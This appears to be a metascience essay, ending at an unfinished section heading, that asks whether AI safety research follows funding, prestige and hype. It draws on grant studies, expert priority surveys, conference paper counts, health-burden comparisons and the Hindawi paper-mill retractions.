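If AI safety researchers were like these scientists, few would act like Ana, the invented researcher who dropped a crucial problem because a foundation announced grants for a fashionable one. But changing topic is probably easier in AI safety. A biologist may need new equipment and years of new training, while someone who attacks language models can start studying their activations with much the same computer and skills. Many safety researchers are also newcomers with no earlier topic to give up. Funders could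 change the field a great deal by choosing which newcomers get a salary, even if they never persuaded an established researcher to switch topics.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined whether winning a targeted grant shifts a scientist's research towards the funder's topic. They used records of 21 calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research from 2011 to 2018, each of which set out a challenge in science or technology. The records covered 1,234 applications, including rejected ones, of which 152 won.

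For each scientist they measured how closely the titles and abstracts of the year's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after. They matched applicants with scientists in the same fields who had not applied, using career length, publication record and earlier similarity to the call. Then they compared how much each group moved:

- Applicants moved towards the call by 0.123 standard deviations more than non-applicants did.
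- Rejected applicants moved by 0.116 standard deviations more than non-applicants.
- Winners moved no further than rejected applicants. The estimated difference was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

So research shifted after the call, but getting the money made no detectable difference. Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they then pursue with other funding. They also allow that some applicants may have proposed work they had already begun. Scientists who were about to change direction anyway would be more likely to apply, and matching on past papers can't account for their plans.

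According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that NIH winners did move towards the call's topic more than rejected applicants, but the difference faded after about five years. Together, the two studies suggest that targeted money has modest effects on established scientists, and that a funder may influence people it never funds. If that holds in AI safety, a list of grants would miss part of a funder's influence. For example, a researcher might spend a month preparing a proposal for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, be rejected, and still publish on the topic.

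Research can also follow attention and prestige without much extra money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* compared topics associated with a prize with similar topics that had none, and found that the prizewinning topics grew much faster afterwards. Among topics with NIH funding records, the prizewinning ones had received the same funding as the others, or slightly less, before the prize, and funding did not explain their growth.

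### How the collapse of FTX could help

A sudden loss of funding unrelated to the quality of the research would be much better evidence than a rising curve. One such loss came in November 2022, when FTX's charitable fund collapsed with the exchange. No published study appears to have used the collapse to test whether safety researchers' topics depend on money, but researchers could adapt the Swedish study's method to do so.

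An investigator would start with the people and organisations to which the fund had given or promised money for AI safety. Each would need a comparison researcher without FTX money who had worked on the same topic, at a similar career stage, with a similar record of papers and forum posts. Matching by topic is important because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed. ChatGPT made some topics more attractive than others, but it should have affected two people working on the same topic in much the same way.

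For everyone in the sample, the investigator would then measure the share of their work that fell on the FTX-funded topic before and after the collapse. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the funded researchers' share falls from 60% to 45%, while the comparison group's falls from 58% to 53%. The effect is −15 − (−5), or −10 percentage points. The comparison group's five-point fall reflects everything else that changed at the time, and the loss of money may explain the remaining ten points.

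This calculation only works if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The investigator should check that they did so before 2022, and repeat the calculation with a false date, such as November 2020, which should show no effect. The investigator should also define the groups using only information from before the shock. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of whether American economists changed their research after the policy shock of early 2025, classifies authors by the university they belonged to before that date, so that nobody changes group by moving afterwards. That study is about political pressure, though, and lost money could have had little direct effect in its setting.

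The FTX fund made its named AI safety grants between February and August 2022, so many recipients had published little with the money when it stopped. The earlier work used for comparison should therefore date from before February 2022. Some recipients had received everything they were promised and lost nothing until it ran out, while others had to return money. The investigator would need to separate these groups, and would expect the largest change among those who lost the most.

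Other funders may also have replaced the lost money. Redwood received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, about a third of the fund's recorded AI safety grants, but Open Philanthropy supported it too. If a recipient replaced its lost grant and stayed on the topic, that would be weak evidence about what happens when funding disappears. Some researchers will have left the field. Excluding them because they have no later papers would leave out the people the collapse affected most, so the study should report departures separately.

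The most serious difficulty is the small number of recipients. For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of researchers in each group and s is how much individual changes vary, measured as a standard deviation. With 60 researchers in each group and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the answer is about 15 points. The study would probably miss the ten-point effect in the example above. To detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, about the size of the Swedish one, it would need more than 1,000 researchers in each group.

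A null result would therefore rule out only a large effect. It also would not show whether money had attracted people to their topics in the first place. If changing topics takes a lot of work, someone who entered a field because of a grant may stay after the grant ends, having already done that work.

A large call for proposals could provide a better test of whether funding draws researchers to a topic. Open Philanthropy knows who applied to its 2025 call, who won and who narrowly missed. An investigator with those names could estimate the effect of receiving the money by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers. Comparing both groups with similar researchers who never applied would help show whether the call itself drew people towards its topics, although some applicants would have been heading there already.

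## Can the importance of a problem be measured and compared with the number of papers?

Judging whether a topic has too many or too few papers requires some measure of how much the topic matters. For AI safety, the available measures are mostly expert opinions, because nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Several groups have asked specialists to score or rank problems, but the answers depend a good deal on the question asked.

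### The expert rankings

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closest to asking what a test of hype needs to know. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated areas from a list of 105 kinds of technical research, choosing the ones they knew. For each area they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey then combined the averages:

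promise = average importance × average tractability

Multiplying importance by tractability gives a maximum score of 25 and penalises an area that is weak on either. An area with scores of 5 and 2 has a promise of 10, while an area with two scores of 4 has 16. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some of these were security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and the rest were attempts to understand models deeply.

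The scores are based on very few answers. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in each area, and about one in ten took part. They gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. Only three people rated the importance of the area in first place, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and all three gave it 5, the highest score. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third.

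The scores also measure agreement with a statement, not how much harm solving a problem would prevent. Two areas can both score 5 for importance even if solving one would save a thousand times as many lives as solving the other. The area in first place scored 11% higher than the one in fifth, but it doesn't necessarily deserve 11% more papers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts about risks instead of research. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk they said they knew about, out of a list of 24, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).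 The points work as probabilities, so 50 points on level 2 and 50 on level 4 give an expected severity of 3.

Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that the order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

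These probabilities may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how tractable each risk was. The closest measure is a second scenario with affordable precautions, in which the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competition and from about 21% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. Those precautions could include laws and company policies as well as research, and a risk that starts higher can fall by more percentage points.

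The ranking of AI security projects depends heavily on whether experts judge importance or cost-effectiveness. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who scored possible projects separately on each. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets ranked first for importance, while an online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the ten most important projects were also among the six most cost-effective.

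Three of the report's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and auditing. Specifications for high-quality red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular's researchers had helped design the interviews and the workshop. The report discloses this, and RAND, a research organisation where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

The two research rankings support each other on confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep a model's data and internal parameters secret while it runs. It came fourth for importance in the security ranking but was not in the top six for cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also considered it important but hard to advance with $10 million.

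The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers produced in 2025, describes research directions but does not rank them, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. A topic's inclusion is good evidence that it belongs on the agenda, but not that it deserves more papers than another topic.

### Are catastrophic risks neglected?

*Whose Safety?* counted the AI safety papers at ten conferences over six years. It found 761 on interpretability but only 28, or 1.3% of the total, on four topics that people often cite as reasons to worry about AI. Of those 28, 14 were on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, two on control and one on biological risk.

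The table matches the five most promising areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey with the closest topics in the conference count. The match is rough because the two projects drew up their lists separately.

| Area in the expert survey | Promise | Closest conference topics | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | None | No figure |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | Dangerous-capability evaluations (11), biological risk (1) | 12 |
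| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | Scalable oversight (113), monitoring (18), control (2) | 133 |
| Evaluations of cyberattack abilities | 19.13 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | The same 11 |

The first row shows how badly categories can fit. Many machine learning researchers study how abilities change with a model's size, but a classifier would probably label most of their papers as general machine learning. A count of safety papers would then include almost no papers on the topic, even if hundreds of people worked on it.

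The gap for evaluations looks real, but its size is uncertain. Each paper is assigned only one main topic, so a paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon would probably count only as red-teaming. If 5% of the papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training belonged with the four small topics, the count for those four would rise from 28 to about 107, or 4.9% of the total. The count also misses evaluations in preprints, workshops and benchmark tracks.

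*Whose Safety?* goes too far when it describes the 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk. Researchers who train models to be honest, or look inside them for signs of deception, may be trying to prevent the same disaster as those who test for scheming. The 28 papers show how rarely researchers at these conferences make any of four particular topics their main subject.

In the company documents they searched, Chalkidis and Søgaard found that attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had grown over the last two years. Developers were therefore doing some work on these risks, even though the topics were rare at conferences. A mention in a company document doesn't show that the work was good or extensive.

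### Overreliance

The same search found very little about harm to people's minds in either company documents or conference papers. Ten of the roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with cognition or mental health, which is about 0.06% of all the papers, or 0.5% of those on safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the task for them.

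Whether this is neglect depends on which of Saeri and colleagues' questions one uses. The closest of their 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked eighth when the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them and 20th when they estimated severity.

If researchers divided 2,000 safety papers evenly among the 24 risks, each risk would get about 83, eight times as many as Chalkidis and Søgaard found on overreliance. Someone who goes by overreliance's eighth-place ranking would expect it to get at least an average share, and would consider ten papers serious neglect. Ten might seem reasonable to someone who goes by its 20th-place ranking and expects fewer than average, but the ranking doesn't show how many fewer. The top five risks differed by only 0.05 points, so a low rank need not mean a much lower score. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing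 a catastrophe even with precautions.

The two rankings may differ because different people answered. All the experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only those who said they knew about a risk rated its severity. Specialists in overreliance may also have been stricter than specialists in weapons about what counts as severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the experts had concerns the severity scale didn't fully capture.

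The scale is a likely cause. It covered ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to privacy, but neither loss of skill nor poor mental health was among them, although the instructions did mention wellbeing. A cyberattack that costs $5 billion is also much easier to place on such a scale than a small loss of concentration in 200 million people.

Chalkidis and Søgaard instead measure importance by how many people use the technology and what they use it for. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 700 million users by mid-2025 and that about 70% of its use was unrelated to work. These figures show how many people could be at risk, but not how many are harmed. The evidence of harm is still limited. In one study they describe, doctors who were used to AI assistance became worse at colonoscopies. In another, people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier,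 although lonely people may simply use it more. Many of the other studies asked people to assess themselves only once.

The colonoscopy study appeared in a medical journal, so a count of machine learning conference papers misses it. Psychologists and education researchers also publish elsewhere. The ten papers are therefore reasonable evidence that machine learning researchers have neglected the problem, but not that scientists in general have. Neglect by machine learning researchers would still matter, because part of the solution may be technical. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training assistants to ask questions that make users think and to encourage heavy users to stop for a while, and research on how to do that is unlikely to appear in a medical journal.

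*Whose Safety?* makes a similar criticism about race. None of the 2,182 papers it classifies as safety mentions Black communities in its abstract, while 77 of those it classifies as ethics do. Part of the difference arises because the project's definitions count most work on social bias as ethics. The project therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, and found that only three described the harm in terms of safety. So researchers do study the problem, but few of them call their work AI safety. Anyone who describes a problem as neglected should therefore specify which group of researchers they mean.

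### Why equally important problems may need different numbers of papers

The most useful definition of neglect is economic. A problem is neglected if spending a little more on it would do more good than spending the same amount elsewhere. Neglect therefore depends on the value of the next paper, which can be very different from the importance of the whole problem.

The first papers on a problem usually teach more than the hundredth. A simple way to express such diminishing returns is to assume that the benefit of n papers is I × ln n, where I is the problem's importance. One more paper then adds about I / n. If each paper costs c, the extra benefit per dollar is I / (n × c). The best division of a budget between two problems makes this equal for both, because otherwise moving money from one to the other would do more good. That gives

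n₁ / n₂ = (I₁ / I₂) × (c₂ / c₁)

If two problems are equally important, but a paper costs $10,000 on the first and $100,000 on the second, the first should have ten times as many papers. Even if the second were twice as important, the first should have five times as many. A study of overreliance that follows people for months probably costs much more than a paper on a new chatbot attack, so some of the imbalance between the two topics would exist even in a perfectly run field.

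The logarithm is only a convenient assumption, and returns can diminish much faster. Once researchers have a good test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the most important step is for developers to run it on every new model. That can prevent a great deal of harm without producing another paper. Many of the security priorities are similar. For example, if a government adopted an excellent deterrence strategy, the number of NeurIPS papers would not increase.

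Secrecy also lowers the count. A detailed paper on how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help an attacker, so the people who ran the tests may publish only a summary, or nothing. Control research may be hard to count if much of it appears on forums. Secrecy would be a weaker explanation for a low count of papers on overreliance, because university researchers can publish their results without helping anyone misuse AI.

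### Easy problems and decisive ones

Even a topic with hundreds of papers can be neglected if all of them deal with the easy part. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment*. His streetlighting argument is that careers and grants reward visible progress, so researchers who choose easier problems are more likely to stay in the field. He accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, but he thinks they mostly aren't, based on arguments he makes elsewhere about what it would take to control AI much more capable than people.

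In the post, Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation. A newcomer finally sees the central difficulty of a problem, doesn't know how to begin, and immediately turns back to something easier. Later she justifies this, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth sees a similar temptation in companies, where a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer the safety expert whose theory permits it. Wentworth would recruit more people with the technical background of someone with a physics PhD and have them work largely apart from the existing field.

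Wentworth's main example of a hard problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated this area high in importance and low in tractability. Experts therefore seem to agree with Wentworth that the problem is important and hard, but they can still disagree about whether more people should work on it now.

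One reply is that the number of papers shouldn't depend on importance alone, because tractability ought to count too. If one problem matters twice as much as another but the same effort is ten times less likely to solve it, the second is the better choice. A reviewer of the post defended much of the field's work on these grounds. The argument is persuasive if tractability means the likelihood of making progress against the harm, but not if it means only the likelihood of producing a paper. A researcher can easily write a paper about finding one more recognisable feature in a model, even if nobody is close to understanding the whole model.

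The promise score only partly avoids this problem. It is based on what $10 million could achieve in two years, which puts any project that needs ten years at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and list the important but less tractable areas separately. A funder who looked only at the main ranking would still favor areas where progress is easier.

Another reply is that work on easy problems can lead to progress on hard ones. The alignment researcher Leo Gao compared alignment with the history of AI itself. Sceptics used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns in language and made no progress towards real intelligence. Researchers made the networks bigger anyway, and scale turned out to be a large part of the answer. Gao argued that most research in any field is poor, but a few people can still make fast progress.

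Wentworth answered that even the most popular work in alignment is poor, so the field rewards the wrong things. He suggested asking whether a result would still be useful after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and AI had changed unpredictably. Gao proposed that interpretability might pass this test. Wentworth largely agreed, saying it could plausibly reach the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So the best-known argument that the field works on easy problems mostly doesn't apply to interpretability, even though it is the agenda critics most often accuse of following hype.

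The history of AI shows that progress doesn't have to begin with the hardest question, but not that today's easy problems are the right ones, because we remember the approach that worked and forget many that didn't. Other participants in the discussion thought that researchers had lost as much time persisting with hard problems without making headway, and pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are decisive. Paper counts can't settle these disagreements. It would be better evidence for working on easier problems if researchers kept using the results in successful work on harder ones.

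### Expert opinion can follow attention too

Expert rankings can help detect hype only if hype hasn't influenced the experts, and it may have. O'Brien and colleagues took many of their research areas from recent literature reviews and recruited mainly people who had published in those areas. The list could easily have omitted a problem that nobody was studying, and few people would have been qualified to rate it. Researchers may also overrate the topics they have chosen, whether they chose them for their importance or because money was available.

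The Delphi method protects experts from some kinds of pressure because answers are anonymous, so nobody knows which came from a famous person. But the experts still see what the group thinks. This improves the ranking when an expert learns of a good argument and changes her mind, but it can also spread a fashion when she moves towards the majority because she thinks it is probably right. Saeri and colleagues also asked for top concerns at a single moment, so a risk that had been in the news could have ranked higher than it would a year later.

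Repeated surveys would help to separate the two. Suppose experts score the same topics every year, and an investigator compares the scores with paper counts and press coverage. If a topic's score tends to rise only after its paper count and press coverage do, the experts may be following attention. If the score rises first and papers follow, researchers may be responding to expert judgement. New evidence could still change all three at once, so the investigator would also want to know the experts' reasons. Saeri and colleagues recommend tracking expert judgement over time, though mainly to learn how it changes as AI improves.

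### What medicine can do with a firmer yardstick

Medical researchers can compare papers with something closer to a measurement of harm. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, combines early death and illness in one unit:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with illness × severity weight)

The severity weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a disease kills one person 30 years early and leaves ten others ill for five years at a weight of 0.2, its burden is 30 + (50 × 0.2), or 40 DALYs. The weights involve judgement, and records are poor in many countries. But the deaths and illnesses have happened, so other researchers can check the figures.

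In *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (2014), James Evans, Jae-Mahn Shim and John Ioannidis used DALYs to compare the worldwide burden of 111 conditions with the number of medical papers on each. They found a slight tendency for conditions with a greater burden to have fewer papers. Within countries, clinical trials did follow the local burden of disease, but rich countries do most of the research, so the diseases of poor countries got less of it. This explanation is much more specific than a complaint that researchers follow fashion, and it suggests that more research capacity in poor countries would help.

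Even in medicine, whether research spending matches a problem's importance depends on how importance is measured. In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the US National Institutes of Health's spending on 29 diseases with several measures of burden. Spending had no clear relationship with how many people had a disease, but a fairly strong one with DALYs (a correlation of 0.62). AIDS and breast cancer received more than their burden predicted, and chronic lung disease received less. Such a mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because burden doesn't measure how likely research is to find a treatment.

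A similar calculation for AI is unreliable because the result depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose 1% of 700 million chatbot users rely on AI so heavily that each loses the equivalent of 2% of a healthy year, every year. The burden is 140,000 DALYs a year. Now suppose an attack carried out with AI would kill a million people, each 40 years early, a loss of 40 million DALYs. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected burden is 400,000 DALYs a year, almost three times that of overreliance. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the expected burden is 40,000 DALYs a year, less than a third of that of overreliance.

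Researchers could replace the invented figures for overreliance with real ones by following users over time and testing their skills and mental health. They have no comparable way to measure the probability of the attack, and existing estimates vary greatly. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years. The study also cites forecasting tournaments that gave figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for far deadlier events. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a tenfold change in the probability is enough to reverse the order in the example.

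A measure of burden for AI would therefore work first for harms that are already common, such as fraud or overreliance. It would be better than asking people how concerned they are, but it could also create a new bias if funders came to prefer problems with a measured burden over those whose victims, if any, are in the future.

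## Do special issues, workshops and mass-produced papers inflate the count?

Even with a good measure of importance, comparing it with paper counts would mislead if the counts had risen for reasons other than more research. Scientific journals have already had this problem. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) reports about 2.82 million indexed articles in 2022, 47% more than in 2016, although the number of working scientists had grown little, if at all. Many of the extra articles appeared in special issues, themed collections that guest editors usually run.

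### Five indicators for journals

Hanson and colleagues compared publishers on five indicators:

- the total number of articles
- the share of articles that appear in special issues
- turnaround time, from an author's first submission to acceptance
- the rejection rate
- impact inflation, a ratio between two citation measures

The last of these needs some explanation:

impact inflation = citations per article / SJR

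The SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) is also based on citations but limits how much prestige a journal can gain from any single source. Suppose two journals both average four citations per article. The first gets them from all over its field and has an SJR of 1.6, so its impact inflation is 2.5. The second gets most of them from itself and two other journals and has an SJR of 0.8, so its impact inflation is 5.

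| Publisher | Articles in 2022 | Growth since 2016 | Share in special issues | Turnaround | Rejection rate | Impact inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPI | 264,000 | +1,080% | 88% | 37 days | 40% | 5.4 |
| Frontiers | 114,000 | +675% | 69% | 72 days | 48% | 4.0 |
| Hindawi | 39,000 | +139% | 62% | 83 days | 74% | 5.0 |
| Springer | 251,000 | +52% | 3% | 157 days | No figure | 3.9 |
| PLOS | 19,000 | −23% | 1% | 198 days | 59% | 2.6 |

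MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi charge authors for each article they publish, so they earn more by accepting more. But PLOS also charges authors and hardly uses special issues, so fees alone can't explain why the other publishers rely on them.

MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi published an estimated increase of about 307,000 special-issue articles between 2016 and 2022, roughly a third of the growth in all indexed articles. The estimate applies each publisher's special-issue share to its total output. Some of those papers would have appeared elsewhere anyway, so special issues didn't add that many papers to the total.

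Careful review should produce widely varying turnaround times, because one author has to fix a paragraph and another has to repeat an experiment. At the three publishers that relied most on special issues, the times became shorter and more alike. Hanson and colleagues also found that MDPI and Hindawi journals with a larger share of special-issue articles rejected fewer submissions.

### Hindawi

Turnaround times at Hindawi showed early signs of trouble that the rejection rate did not. When the publisher Wiley bought the company in January 2021, paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell authorship of them, were already using its special issues. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) describes the guest editors as either inattentive or perhaps knowingly ignoring the problem.

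The publishing analyst Christos Petrou later compared how long special-issue and regular papers spent in peer review at Hindawi. Until 2019, special-issue papers got through about a week faster, which is normal for invited work. By the second quarter of 2020, the gap was 38 days. In 2022, Hindawi accepted special-issue papers in 67 days on average and regular papers in 123. At one journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, the gap reached 90 days.

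The investigation began only in April 2022, after a journal's editor in chief raised concerns about one special issue, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Hindawi retracted more than 500 articles from 16 journals later that year. Wiley then paused the special issues, losing $9 million in revenue, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023). In one case, a professor had used a former student's email account to edit two special issues containing nearly 300 articles, most of them gibberish.

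Hindawi retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in a single year. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) puts the lost revenue for that financial year at $35–40 million. By May 2024, Wiley had retracted over 11,300 papers in two years and discontinued 19 Hindawi journals, according to ISSN's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024). Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* reports that Wiley described the closures as normal business practice.

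Hindawi's reported rejection rate was 74%, up three percentage points since 2020 and the highest of the five publishers for which Hanson and colleagues had figures. Someone relying on that number would have thought Hindawi unusually strict. Turnaround times can mislead too. In the discussion of Petrou's analysis, one reader pointed out that MDPI's times are so uniform that the same comparison would show nothing there. Another argued that a fast publisher may just be efficient, and that the real warning sign at Hindawi was the difference between two kinds of paper it published.

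Retractions do not fully correct an inflated count either, because a paper with little substance but a real author and a real reviewer stays in the record. Even if all 11,300 retracted papers came from Hindawi, they would equal only about 5% of the 226,612 Hindawi articles from 2016 to 2022 that Hanson and colleagues collected.

A change in editorial policy can also look like a change in the amount of research. *Frontiers in Oncology* took 77 days to accept a paper in July 2022 and 103 days a year later. Its output fell from about 7,650 papers in 2022 to 3,700 in 2024, so a count based on that journal would show cancer research falling by about half. Petrou thinks the journal may have added checks after seeing what happened at Hindawi.

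### Do the indicators carry over to AI safety?

Of these measures, only the total number of papers is easy to apply to AI safety, because most AI safety papers appear on arXiv or at conferences. Preprints have no acceptance date, so their turnaround time can't be measured. Nearly identical turnaround times are a warning sign at MDPI, but they are normal at conferences, which announce their decisions all at once.

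Conferences publish their acceptance rates. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) gives a rate of 24.52% for the main track of NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS would have to break that rate down by topic to show whether reviewers were easier on safety papers. Impact inflation depends on journal rankings, so a study of citation trading in AI safety needs other methods.

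The indicators are more useful for the few journal special issues on AI safety. The best documented is in *Philosophical Studies* and grew out of a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and tries to expand the field. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists the issue among the fellowship's achievements and gives November 1, 2023 as the deadline for papers. The guest editors were Dan Hendrycks, who founded the center, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who was a fellow there in 2023.

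The fellows wrote eighteen papers, but the centre does not report how many went into the special issue, how many papers the issue contained or how long review took. The $50,000 in funding it mentions was for a workshop.

An organisation that wanted philosophers to work on AI safety therefore supported some of them and helped create a place to publish their work. This support can raise the number of papers on a topic, and the centre openly says it wants to encourage this research, but that is not evidence of lax review. By October 2023, the fellowship's news page also listed four papers in other journals, including the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, so fellows could publish outside the special issue.

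Anyone could test the review times. Springer, which publishes *Philosophical Studies*, puts submission and acceptance dates on its article pages, and Hanson and colleagues collected such dates automatically. The difficulty is the small size of a single issue. Suppose an issue has 20 papers, review times have a standard deviation of 90 days, and there are plenty of regular papers for comparison. The smallest gap the test would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

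2.8 × 90 / √20 ≈ 56 days

That is as large as the gap at Hindawi in 2022. The test would probably miss a smaller one.

There are other collections on AI safety or related subjects:

- Lazar (2024), in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies*, announced a separate issue of that journal, with eight papers out by March 2024 and a couple more to come.
- *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, an MDPI special issue under the guest editor Roman Yampolskiy, invited papers on topics such as value alignment and off-switches.
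- Dias (2026), in *CFP*, invited papers on the ethics, safety and governance of AI agents for the journal *AI and Ethics*. One of the guest editors works at Google Research.

MDPI's 37-day average covers all its journals, so it doesn't show how carefully reviewers assessed the papers in Yampolskiy's special issue. There is too little data on AI safety special issues to tell whether those issues lowered standards.

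These four collections are also unlikely to explain the field's growth. If each had 20 papers, the total would be 80, or about 2% of the 3,813 safety papers that the arXiv search found for 2025 alone. But one programme could make a large difference to the count for a small topic. The philosophy fellowship produced 18 papers, about half as many as the 37 on agent foundations that *Whose Safety?* found at ten conferences over six years.

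### Workshops, tracks and fellowships

In machine learning, the nearest equivalent to a special issue is a workshop, a themed meeting of about a day held as part of a conference. Workshop organisers often invite papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals (22%) for its three 2026 sites. Each workshop then chooses its own papers, so the 22% is not an acceptance rate for papers.

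Of the 48 workshops in Sydney, one has "safety" in its title, and about half a dozen others cover related subjects such as interpretability, alignment and the evaluation of agents. The number of workshops doesn't show how many papers they will add, because some take dozens and others may take none. If all 102 workshops took 50 papers each, they would add 5,100, nearly as many as the roughly 5,300 that NeurIPS accepted for its main track in 2025.

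The organisers announced the workshops on August 10 and suggested August 29 as the deadline for papers. Researchers can rarely do a new study in nineteen days, so many workshop papers probably report work that was already under way. Workshops let researchers get criticism of such work before they finish it.

A count can include the same work twice. Counts of main-conference papers leave out workshop papers, but an arXiv search finds those that authors post there. If authors later expand a workshop paper, it gets a second arXiv entry if they post it under a new title, but not if they replace the old version. Forum posts can also duplicate papers. For example, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* shares the philosophy fellows' drafts on LessWrong to get feedback.

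A dedicated conference track on safety would resemble a special issue more closely, because its papers go into the proceedings. If the track accepted a much larger share of submissions than the rest of the conference, researchers would have a reason to relabel their work as safety. A higher acceptance rate could also mean the track attracted better papers, so an investigator would need to compare the reviewers' scores.

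Fellowships and hackathons (short competitions for teams to build or test something) can also expect participants to produce a paper. Field-building, which includes fellowships, is the largest category of grants in the LessWrong history, so even a few papers per fellow could add many to the count. No published study appears to have tracked how many papers these programmes produce or what becomes of them.

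Deadlines may also influence which topics people choose. Someone expected to produce a paper in three months would be sensible to test a new attack on a chatbot rather than begin a two-year study of how people come to rely on one. Even if every paper were honest and competent, the programme would still push the field towards questions that can be answered in the time it allows.

Several figures would help to show whether these programmes inflate the count:

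| Figure | What would suggest inflation | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers per author, with credit for joint work divided | A sharp rise with no change in the type of work | Yes, from arXiv and conference records |
| Acceptance rate of a safety track or workshop | A rate far above the main conference's | Only if the organisers release it |
| Review time in a special issue | Much faster acceptance than for regular papers in the same journal | Often, from the dates on the articles |
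| Share of workshop and fellowship papers that later pass fuller peer review | A falling share as the number of papers rises | Partly, by matching authors and titles |
| Papers per study | More papers from the same data or experiment | No, someone has to read them |

The first row divides credit for each paper among its co-authors because teamwork can make people look more productive than they are. If 100 researchers write 200 papers alone, they average two papers each. If they write the same 200 papers in teams of four, they average eight each, although the field has produced no more papers.

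### The 113 papers

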